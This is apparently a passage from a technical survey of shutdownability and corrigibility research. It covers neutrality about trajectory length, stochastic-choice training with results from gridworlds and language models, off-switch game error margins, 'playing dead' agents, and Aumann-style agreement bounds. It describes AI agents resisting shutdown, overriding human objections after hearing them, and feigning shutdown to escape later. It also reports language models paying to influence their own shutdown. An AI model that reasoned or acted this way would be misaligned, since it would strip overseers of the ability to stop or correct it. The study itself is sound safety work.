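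Thornley then adds an assumption. He expects that if competent agents lack a preference between some lotteries, they won't give up anything they value to shift probability between them. Similarly, if a shop picked your flavour by spinning a wheel and you had no preference among the flavours, you would refuse to pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Together with a version of POST for lotteries, this assumption implies *Neutrality*, the principle that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

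He illustrates this with a misaligned agent that wants paperclips:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for early and late shutdown. Resisting would leave it with one paperclip fewer in each case, so it allows shutdown.

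With further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over trajectory lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment, so it effectively uses fixed probabilities for early and late shutdown. In this example, allowing shutdown is ahead by one paperclip whatever those probabilities are, and it stays ahead if each of the four paperclip numbers is off by less than 0.5.

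### When resisting is free or informative

The argument works only if resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could put toward its goal. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resisting takes time, energy or computation. If resisting neither hinders nor helps the goal, Neutrality does not determine what the agent does. If resisting happens to help, the agent will resist, as when a paperclip maker builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley considers such accidents manageable if there are several ways to shut the agent down. An agent might also build other agents that do resist shutdown. He expects it to do so openly, since hiding them would take resources away from its goal.

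A harder case arises when the agent treats survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose it thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips after early shutdown and 10 after late shutdown, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3. Under Neutrality+, the agent resists if its fixed probability of late shutdown is above one in eight. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would choose the form of resistance that uses the fewest resources. In his example, this raises its chance of surviving from 0.1 to 0.1001.

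### An agent that is only nearly neutral

An agent that satisfies POST still lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths when the options change, but training may produce an agent that satisfies POST only approximately. Thornley's definition allows for one kind of error, uneven random choice. An agent that chose the long trajectory 99 times in 100 would still lack a preference, and his proof would still apply to it. But someone who chooses pistachio 99 times in 100 might well pay a little to make pistachio even more likely. The more uneven the choice, the less plausible the assumption that the agent won't accept costs to change the odds.

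By this definition, an agent has a preference only if it chooses the better option every time, so an agent that slips once in a million choices has no preferences. This matters less in practice, because such an agent will rarely make the wrong choice.

A small leak in neutrality is more serious. Suppose an agent gives weight 1 − ε to the Neutrality+ score and weight ε to ordinary expected paperclips. In the table, resisting loses 1 on the first score and gains 0.6 on the second, so the agent resists only if

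0.6ε > 1 − ε,

that is, if ε is above 0.625. But if late shutdown were worth 1,000 paperclips when the agent allowed it, and 999 when it resisted, resisting would raise the ordinary expectation from 100.9 to 899.1. The loss on the neutral score would still be 1. The agent would now resist if ε were above about 0.00125, or one part in 800. If late shutdown were still worth only 3 paperclips and resisting cost 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold would be about one part in 160.

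An exactly neutral agent ignores how much a longer run is worth, so no change to its options makes it resist shutdown. This holds only if its disposition has no error at all. If the value of a longer run affects the agent's choices even slightly, the agent will resist once that value is high enough.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a way to train agents towards POST. The agent plays many rounds in the same environment without being able to tell which lengths it chose before. Its reward in each round is its score, as a fraction of the best possible score for the length it chose, multiplied by a discount. If it has already chosen that length *n* times before round *i*, and *k* lengths are available, the discount is

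λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short length in both of the first two rounds, choosing it again earns 0.9 of the normal reward, while choosing the long length earns 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice*, tested this method on neural networks. Their agents collected coins in *gridworlds*, small mazes of square cells, each of which contained a button that delayed shutdown. They measured two things. *Neutrality* scores were 0 if the agent always chose the same length and 1 if it chose evenly between two. *Usefulness* scores gave the coins collected as a fraction of the maximum for the chosen length. The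 results on unfamiliar gridworlds, for two standard training algorithms called PPO and A2C, were

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

An agent that consistently split its choices about 79 to 21 would get a neutrality score of 0.747. The agents with the ordinary reward did better in the gridworlds they had trained on, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helped the other agents avoid overfitting.

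They also trained four language models on written choices between shutdown times, then tested them on a different kind of choice. In one example, a model is writing a case brief. It has a 65% chance of early shutdown, which would give the brief a score of 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, which would give it a 9. The model can write a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but doing so lowers both scores by 2. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because the brief is worse whether shutdown comes early or late. The table shows how often the models accepted lower scores to influence shutdown, in this test and in another where the expected gain was small.

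| Model | Ordinary reward | New reward | Ordinary reward, small gain | New reward, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

Cullen and colleagues corrected these figures in October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly driven their earlier results. The training moved every model in the intended direction. It seems to have done more than add noise, since two of the models accepted the cost less than half the time when the gain was small, which random guessing alone wouldn't produce. All four still influenced shutdown in at least 94% of cases where this raised the score for some length and lowered it for none.

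Even so, the models are a long way from Neutrality. On the choices it was trained for, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.88 for neutrality, close to the 0.90 or so that a fair coin would score. Yet the model still paid to influence shutdown three times out of four. So a model can choose almost evenly between lengths and still violate the assumption that connects random choice to refusing costs. The leaky agent described above would write the script only if ε were above about 0.83. The models also paid less often when the gain was small, whereas an exactly neutral agent would refuse regardless of the gain. These results come from hypothetical choices in short prompts, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents in more complex environments.

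### Money pumps

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. Suppose an agent has a long trajectory with 6 paperclips, and someone offers to swap it for a short one with 3. The agent lacks a preference between them, so it accepts half the time. If it accepts, they offer a long trajectory with 5 paperclips in exchange for the short one, and it accepts half the time. A quarter of the time, the agent ends up with 5 paperclips when it could have kept 6. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself, and the Second Theorem would then apply again.

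Thornley replies that the agent can use resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that had given up 6 paperclips would refuse the swap that left it with 5. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley thinks it only matters whether engineers can build the agent, not whether a philosopher would call it rational. That seems right, but training would then also have to teach the agent to stick to plans. The agent would lose little from an occasional lapse in this example. But an agent that could rewrite its own preferences, and expected to keep lapsing, might have a reason to make them complete.

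### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for each possible length of its run but ignores its influence on the length. In his gridworld example, an ordinary agent presses a button that extends its run from two steps to five and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and Thorstad points out that its loss grows without limit as the coins available in the longer run increase.

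The neutral agent in this example loses at most half of what an ordinary agent would collect, because it still chooses the longer run half the time. It does worse when it must give something up for a longer run. In the earlier example with 1,000 paperclips, an agent that refuses to give up one paperclip for a longer run expects 100.9 paperclips instead of 899.1, or about 11% as many. That is a severe loss if the user wanted the paperclips, but the refusal is what the training was for if the user wanted to be able to stop the agent. The size of the loss therefore depends on how often a task requires an agent to protect its own running time, as a long project might on computers that other people can reclaim.

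Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score does not measure this loss, since it compares the agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, but the experiments so far have not tested this.

### Strict priority and learning error

The other way to avoid an exact balance is to rank obeying shutdown strictly above the task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, treat the shutdown instruction as an additional feature of each action. If a human's preferences about the instruction were independent of their preferences about the task, an action's utility would be the sum of an instruction part and a task part, and Thornley's problem would return. The paper therefore makes the instruction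 part depend on what the human has said, so that shutting down is better if the human said "shut down" and worse if not. It also gives the instruction part lexical priority over the task part.

Benavoli and colleagues note that such a preference is hard to learn from data about people's choices. One reason is that any finite set of choices consistent with an infinite priority is also consistent with a large enough finite penalty. If people have always chosen shutdown over tasks worth up to 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 for disobeying explains their choices equally well. An agent that learned this penalty would disobey for a task worth 2,000.

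Preference gaps have a similar problem. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose in this way will look irrational, because they may choose differently when asked again. A model that learned from such data could treat a gap as noise. Thornley's method avoids this by rewarding the agent's own random choices.

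Now suppose that training has given the agent a strict priority for obedience over its task, but that the agent slightly misjudges how obedient each option is. Errors of any size in its estimates of the task's value do not impair shutdown. If each obedience score is off by at most *e*, the agent chooses an option whose true score is at most 2*e* below the best, so small errors cause only small losses of obedience.

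A tiny error in the scores can make the agent less useful, because it can decide between options that obey equally well. Such errors can also affect safety when there are several ranked objectives. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, for example, ranks four above the task. If the agent learned the top one as a continuous score, small errors would break nearly every tie on it, and the other three would almost never affect the agent's choice.

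Coarse scores keep small errors from changing how an agent ranks its options. Suppose each option either obeys, with a true score of 1, or disobeys, with a true score of 0. An agent that rounds its estimates to the nearest whole number then ranks the options correctly as long as every estimate is off by less than 0.5. But the errors have to stay below 0.5 in every situation the agent meets, including ones unlike its training, where they may be much larger.

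## How much error can theorems about deferring to humans absorb?

Utility indifference and Neutrality are meant to make an agent stop caring about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead aims to give an AI a reason to keep its off switch working. The AI in the model wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is, so the human's decision to switch it off is useful evidence.

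### The value of waiting

A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can

- act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth *U*,
- switch itself off, which is worth 0, or
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it (*U*) or switches the robot off (0).

A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average weighted by the robot's probabilities. Without the human, the robot would get the better of E[*U*] and 0, so the value of deferring is

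Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Let *G* be the expected gain, E[max(*U*, 0)], and *L* the expected loss, E[max(−*U*, 0)]. Since E[*U*] = *G* − *L*, Δ is the smaller of *G* and *L*. By waiting, a robot that would otherwise act avoids the expected loss, and one that would otherwise switch itself off gets the expected gain. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad (Theorem 1).

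Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so Δ is 4. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the robot still waits, but Δ is only 0.1.

### How often the human can be wrong

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever *U* is. Waiting is then worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*, which beats both alternatives as long as

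*e* < min(*G*, *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot waits if the human errs less than 40% of the time. With 0.99 and 0.01, the limit falls to 1%. The result is structurally stable in both cases, but the margin for human error shrinks as the robot grows more confident.

The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. If the 1% outcome is −100 instead of −10, the limit on the human's error rate rises from 1% to about 9%, and if it is −990, the limit is 50%. A robot that gives proper weight to rare disasters will therefore defer to a fairly unreliable human.

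Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly consider robots whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve. The margin then depends on how many standard deviations the average lies from zero:

| Average of *U*, in standard deviations | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.013% |

A robot that is certain of *U* is willing to wait only if the human never errs (Corollary 1), which makes this a knife-edge result. Even then, it gains nothing by waiting when it already knows the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a similar case, in which the human presses the switch at random, to utility indifference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that when the human is only boundedly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

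A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the human allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how noisy the human's decisions are. In the two examples above, the robot waits if β is below about 25 and about 2.2 respectively. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

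Δ = σ² × (average slope of the human's policy) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope is how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its value rises a little. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random. As σ shrinks, the first term gets smaller and the second dominates.

The theorems also tolerate limited violations of two further premises. The first is that the robot loses little utility by asking the human, a condition that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits to Freedman and Gleave. With a perfectly rational human, the robot will accept a loss of up to Δ to ask, which is 4 in the first example and 0.1 in the second. The second premise is that the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot might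 disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide.

Designers could widen the margin by making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

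### Why deference is not guaranteed

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the probability of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. The formula above gives the same limit, since *L* is 0.5 and *G* is 40.5.

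Neth argues that assuming an error rate below 1.2% would not remove the problem, because for any rate above zero there is a similar case in which Rob is confident enough not to ask. For any given belief that leaves room for both gain and loss, the robot defers if the error rate is small enough, but no single rate above zero is small enough for every belief. So the claim that a particular robot defers in a particular case is structurally stable, while the claim that robots uncertain about our preferences always defer is knife-edge.

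Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning her answer. A robot that defers has to do what her answer indicates, while one that only learns it can still book the hotel after she refuses. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she answered, so learning her answer is worth 40, the same as not asking. An AI could therefore be willing to hear human objections and still override them.

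If Rob's beliefs are accurate, this hardly hurts Alice. With an error rate of 2%, she expects 40 from the booking, only 0.5 less than if Rob understood her perfectly. In general, the best available option falls short of what a flawless human would achieve by at most *e*(*G* + *L*). The human's expected utility therefore falls only gradually as errors become more common, even where the robot stops deferring.

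The danger is that Rob's beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the booking is really worth between −90 and 10. Booking without asking would then lose 40 on average, while asking with a 2% error rate would lose 0.32. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted deference to protect people from a badly specified goal. Neth points out that if human signals can mislead, designers have to specify the robot's prior well instead, which is presumably just as hard.

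He also doubts that AI agents will always value information. The argument for deference resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally refuse free information, because the evidence might mislead it. Any non-zero chance of failing to update correctly also makes refusal rational in some situation. Real agents will at best approximate Bayes' rule, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

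Neth concludes that "provably beneficial" AI faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions support interesting proofs but may not be true of real agents, and weak assumptions prove very little. Stating the margin is a partial way out. A theorem could assume that the human errs less than 1% of the time, and that the expected loss is at least 1% of *G* + *L* whenever the robot would otherwise act. These assumptions don't require perfection, and they imply that the robot waits in all those cases. Someone would still have to show that the robot's confidence stays within that limit in every situation it meets, but the robots that most need correcting are those that have become wrongly confident.

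### An error the AI does not know about

Carey perturbs a different premise, that the AI has the right description of what the human might want. In his simplest game, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action to the AI, which doesn't know θ. There is a 10% chance that a sign error has changed the AI's formula to 2 + 52θ. An AI with that error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

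As in Carey's games with an avoidable button, the human then loses 50 in 5% of cases. That outweighs anything they could gain in the other cases, where the most they can get is 2, so the whole game has a negative value however they play. If the probability of a faulty formula is *q*, the best the human can expect is

1.5(1 − *q*) − 24*q* = 1.5 − 25.5*q*,

which is −1.05 when *q* is 10%. The game is worth playing only if *q* is below about 5.9%.

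Adding a shutdown instruction after the risky action doesn't help. The faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the instruction. It is uncertain about θ, as the off-switch game requires, but it is certain of the formula, which contains the mistake.

A sign error is a large error with a small probability. Small errors in the formula would do no harm here. The AI would still follow the human's recommendation if it used 50 instead of 52, or any other number from slightly above 1 upward.

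Carey argues that faulty priors and discount rates would cause similar problems. To be safe this way, an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning properly over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He prefers a weaker assumption, such as that one small, verified module works. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown instructions, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an expected value of 0.9, which stays positive for any *q* below 1. However, the AI may find a way to avoid the instruction, a weakness Carey uses in his later games.

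*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask for oversight. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns from, so deference no longer depends on its uncertainty about human preferences. Errors in those rewards become the main concern.

### When the AI knows something the human does not

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues drop this premise but keep a rational human who wants the same things as the AI. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

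| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. The expected payoff rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the human still approves only on version 2.0. This is the only optimal way to play, and it remains so if each of the four payoffs is off by less than 1, so the failure of deference is structurally stable too.

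Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. In their example, this also holds when the AI has a little relevant private information. Suppose the AI's check of the code is right with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.5, the check gives no information, and always asking is optimal. When the check indicates legacy code, running it on version 1.0 has an expected payoff of 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.625. Always asking therefore remains optimal up to that accuracy.

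Between the extremes, giving the human more information doesn't always make the AI defer more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version. If the human can see the whole number, it is best for the AI to run one of the two types of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so the human is better off with less oversight. Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less.

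Communication has similarly uneven effects. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal. But in some games, letting the AI send just one more kind of message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Garber and colleagues prove that better information and communication never lower the expected payoff when both sides play optimally, so the human benefits when the AI defers less in these games. This result assumes that the AI and the human share a goal. An AI with Carey's sign error would also act without asking, so the human could not tell from an AI's silence whether it shared their goal.

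### The same agent in a slightly different environment

Developers test an AI in one environment and use it in another. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in the first environment will still accept it in the second. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model that consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, rewards, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Some states, called *safe*, represent shutdown, and an agent that enters one can't leave.

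Their first result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. They call an environment (*N*, ε)-safe if every policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible from every state shuts down in at most *N* steps on average. In this setting the rewards already favour accepting shutdown, whereas theorems about power-seeking concern how often rewards favour avoiding it.

To compare environments, Gunter and colleagues first measure the distance between a state *s* in one and a state *t* in the other. The states are close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to similar states. In symbols, *d*(*s*, *t*) is the largest value, over all actions, of

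c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × W(difference in next states).

The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to 1. Turning one distribution over next states into the other requires moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance *d* it moves. This means *d* appears in its own definition, but the equation has exactly one solution because c_T is below 1. For example, if an agent can never leave either of two states, and one gives a reward of 0.1 per step while the other gives 0, then *d* = 0.1c_R + c_T*d*. Since c_R = 1 − c_T, *d* is 0.1.

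The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to its nearest counterpart in the other. The environments can have different numbers of states. For example, splitting a state into two identical copies gives an environment at distance zero from the original.

By Theorem 5.7, for every (*N*, ε)-safe environment there is some positive δ such that any environment closer than δ to it is (*N* + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that the nearby environment's safe states are *isolated*, meaning more than √δ away from all its other states. The average time to shutdown therefore grows by at most one step. Gunter and colleagues add that a small enough δ makes this increase arbitrarily small, so safety degrades gracefully.

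The theorem doesn't give the size of δ, which could be tiny. Consider an agent that shuts down with probability 1/*N* at each step, so that it runs for *N* steps on average. It will run for more than *N* + 1 steps if that probability falls by more than

1/*N* − 1/(*N* + 1) = 1/(*N*(*N* + 1)).

This kind of guarantee is weakest for agents that run for a long time before shutting down. The tolerated error is about 0.009 for an agent that runs for 10 steps, but only about one in a million for 1,000 steps. The environments must be even closer for the proof to apply, because it guarantees only that the probabilities differ by at most √δ. For the 10-step agent, δ would have to be below about 0.00008.

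### Playing dead

The isolation condition is essential. Gunter and colleagues add a "playing dead" state to a safe environment and redirect every transition that led to shutdown to this new state. There, the agent can stay forever, or it can choose an action that gives a tiny reward δ and lets it escape with probability δ at each step. Escaping gives it access to further rewards, so an optimal agent chooses that action.

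Suppose γ is 0.9, δ is 0.0001 and no two states are more than 1 apart. Then the distance *d* between the new state and real shutdown is at most about 0.001. An agent in the new state would appear shut down for 10,000 steps on average, then resume its activities. It can never reach a safe state, since no transition leads to one any more. This happens however small δ is, so an arbitrarily small change to the environment destroys safety completely.

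Gunter and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive and compare it to digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments. But the agent in this example has no way to shut down properly, so the problem lies as much in the environment as in the agent. A real counterpart might be a computer that suspends an AI program instead of ending it, and occasionally resumes it.

The example depends on the distance measure *d*, which discounts the future, so an escape after thousands of steps adds very little to the distance. Engineers would therefore need to check that nothing in the new environment closely resembles shutdown without being shutdown, and they can't learn this from the environment they tested in.

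It is just as easy to turn an agent that never shuts down into one that does. If every action in an unsafe environment gains a one-in-a-million chance of ending in shutdown, every policy shuts down within a million steps on average. "This agent never shuts down" is therefore also a knife-edge result, although shutdown after a million steps may come far too late.

### A bound for language models

The second result of Gunter and colleagues concerns a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and doesn't require a reward function. A state consists of the model's *embedding* of its input (the list of numbers that represents the input at one of the model's layers) and facts about the world that the model can't see. Each action is a *token*, a piece of text that the model produces. Safety is now the probability that the model eventually shuts down.

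They measure a change to the environment by

½ × |S| × *b* × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities),

where |S| is the number of states and *b* limits how fast the model's output probabilities change as an embedding moves. Theorem 6.5 shows that a small enough change lowers the probability of shutdown by at most *B* times its size, with

*B* = *T*(1 + *T*) × (number of safe states), where *T* = 1/(1 − λ).

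Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between the states from which the model can still reach shutdown. λ is close to 1 if the model can run for a long time. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, *B* is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most 0.11. With λ = 0.99, *B* is 10,100, and the limit for the same change is 10.1, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

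Under this measure, small changes can't suddenly destroy safety. The "playing dead" environment is no longer close to the original, because it redirects all the transitions to shutdown and the measure counts those changes in full. But the measure also multiplies any movement of the embeddings by the number of states, and a language model has an enormous number of possible inputs. With a million states and *b* = 1, moving a single embedding by 0.001 counts as a change of 500, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

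Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to cover realistic changes, and suggest experiments to find out whether models remain safe beyond them. They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model will be better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart. Developers can at least measure that distance directly.

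Both theorems also count an agent as safe if it shuts down eventually, even if it resists at first and causes harm in the meantime. Gunter and colleagues propose extending their results to the stricter standard of Carey and Everitt, which requires keeping the human vigilant.

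## What is left of Aumann's agreement theorem when its premises are only nearly true?

In the off-switch game with private information, the AI can always wait for the human if it can first tell them everything it has observed. But two parties often exchange only their conclusions, such as "I think there is a 70% chance that this code is safe". Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

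Agents have a *common prior* if they start from the same probability distribution and differ only in what they have since learned. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists and economists assume a common prior in most models of differing information, but they still dispute its justification. Neither premise will hold exactly for real people or machines.

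### The proof

The model has a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. Each agent's information divides the states into groups called *cells*. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but can't distinguish between the states in it.

Suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for an event A is q1 and agent 2's is q2. Then there is a set of states M that contains the true state, consists of whole cells for both agents, and has these two posteriors throughout. (If M cut through somebody's cell, that agent would think a state outside M possible, and the chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" would break there.) The proof then takes three steps:

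- P(A | M) is the average of agent 1's posteriors over its cells in M, weighted by their probabilities. They are all q1, so P(A | M) = q1.
- By the same argument for agent 2, P(A | M) = q2.
- Both agents use the same P, so q1 = q2.

Only the last step of the proof needs the common prior. Agents with different priors P1 and P2 would have q1 = P1(A | M) and q2 = P2(A | M), and we can use these expressions to work out what happens when the priors differ slightly.

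### Four states

Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the event occurs in states 1 and 4. Agent 1 can't tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4. Agent 2 recognises state 4 but can't tell the other three apart.

| State | Event occurs | Agent 1's posterior | Agent 2's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

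The true state is 1. Agent 1 knows that the state is 1 or 2, so it knows that agent 2's posterior is 1/3. Agent 2 knows that agent 1's posterior is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every state. Each agent therefore knows the other's posterior, yet the two posteriors differ.

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because the posteriors aren't common knowledge. Agent 2 thinks the state might be 3. In state 3, agent 1 would think the state might be 4, where agent 2's posterior is 1. So agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior.

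The agents announce their posteriors in turn. Agent 1 says 1/2, and agent 2 learns nothing from it. Agent 2 says 1/3, which rules out state 4. If the state were 3, agent 1 would now know it and say 0, so when agent 1 says 1/2 again, that rules out state 3. Agent 2 is left with states 1 and 2, and its posterior becomes 1/2 as well.

### Nearly common knowledge

Aumann's theorem is knife-edge if we measure closeness to common knowledge by the number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows". *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that, for any number *n*, agents can repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 rounds and agree only in round *n*. Each round adds to what they know about each other, but no finite number of levels guarantees agreement. Rubinstein's electronic mail game shows that people with many levels of knowledge can also act differently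 than they would with common knowledge.

In 1989 Monderer and Samet measured closeness to common knowledge by replacing knowledge with belief of at least some probability *p*. A set of states is *evident p-belief* if, whenever it contains the true state, every agent gives it a probability of at least *p*. A fact is *common p-belief* if the true state lies in such a set and, at every state in the set, every agent gives the fact a probability of at least *p*. Monderer and Samet proved that if two agents' posteriors for an event are common *p*-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) halved the bound to 1 − *p*.

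Neeman's proof follows Aumann's closely. For each agent, take all the states in which that agent gives the evident set a probability of at least *p*. Each agent's collection consists of whole cells, and at least a share *p* of its probability lies in the overlap with the other agent's collection. Let *z* be the probability of the event given the overlap. Each agent's posterior is an average over its own collection, so it is at least *pz* (if the event never happens outside the overlap) and at most *pz* + (1 − *p*) (if it always does). Both posteriors lie in this interval, so they differ by at most 1 − *p*. When *p* is 1 they are equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

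The posteriors in the four-state example are common 2/3-belief, since agent 2 gives states 1 and 2 a combined probability of 2/3. Neeman's bound on the gap is then 1/3, and the actual gap is 1/6. An example of Neeman's shows that no smaller bound holds in general. It has *p* = 0.9 and three states, left, middle and right, with probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Agent 1 cannot tell left from middle, and agent 2 cannot tell middle from right. In the middle state, agent 1 is certain that the state is left or middle, while agent 2 gives this a probability of 0.9. These posteriors are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1, which equals the bound.

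Exact agreement therefore fails for every *p* below 1, but the disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) extends this kind of result to plausibility measures, which are a more general way to represent belief than probabilities.

These bounds concern agents with exact posteriors and a countable list of states. On a continuous scale, any exact posterior usually has probability zero, so agents will never have common knowledge of one. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) uses ranges instead. If it is common knowledge that one agent's posterior lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and the other's lies in another range, the two ranges must overlap. Agents who have common knowledge only of rounded posteriors can therefore disagree by at most the combined width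 of the two ranges.

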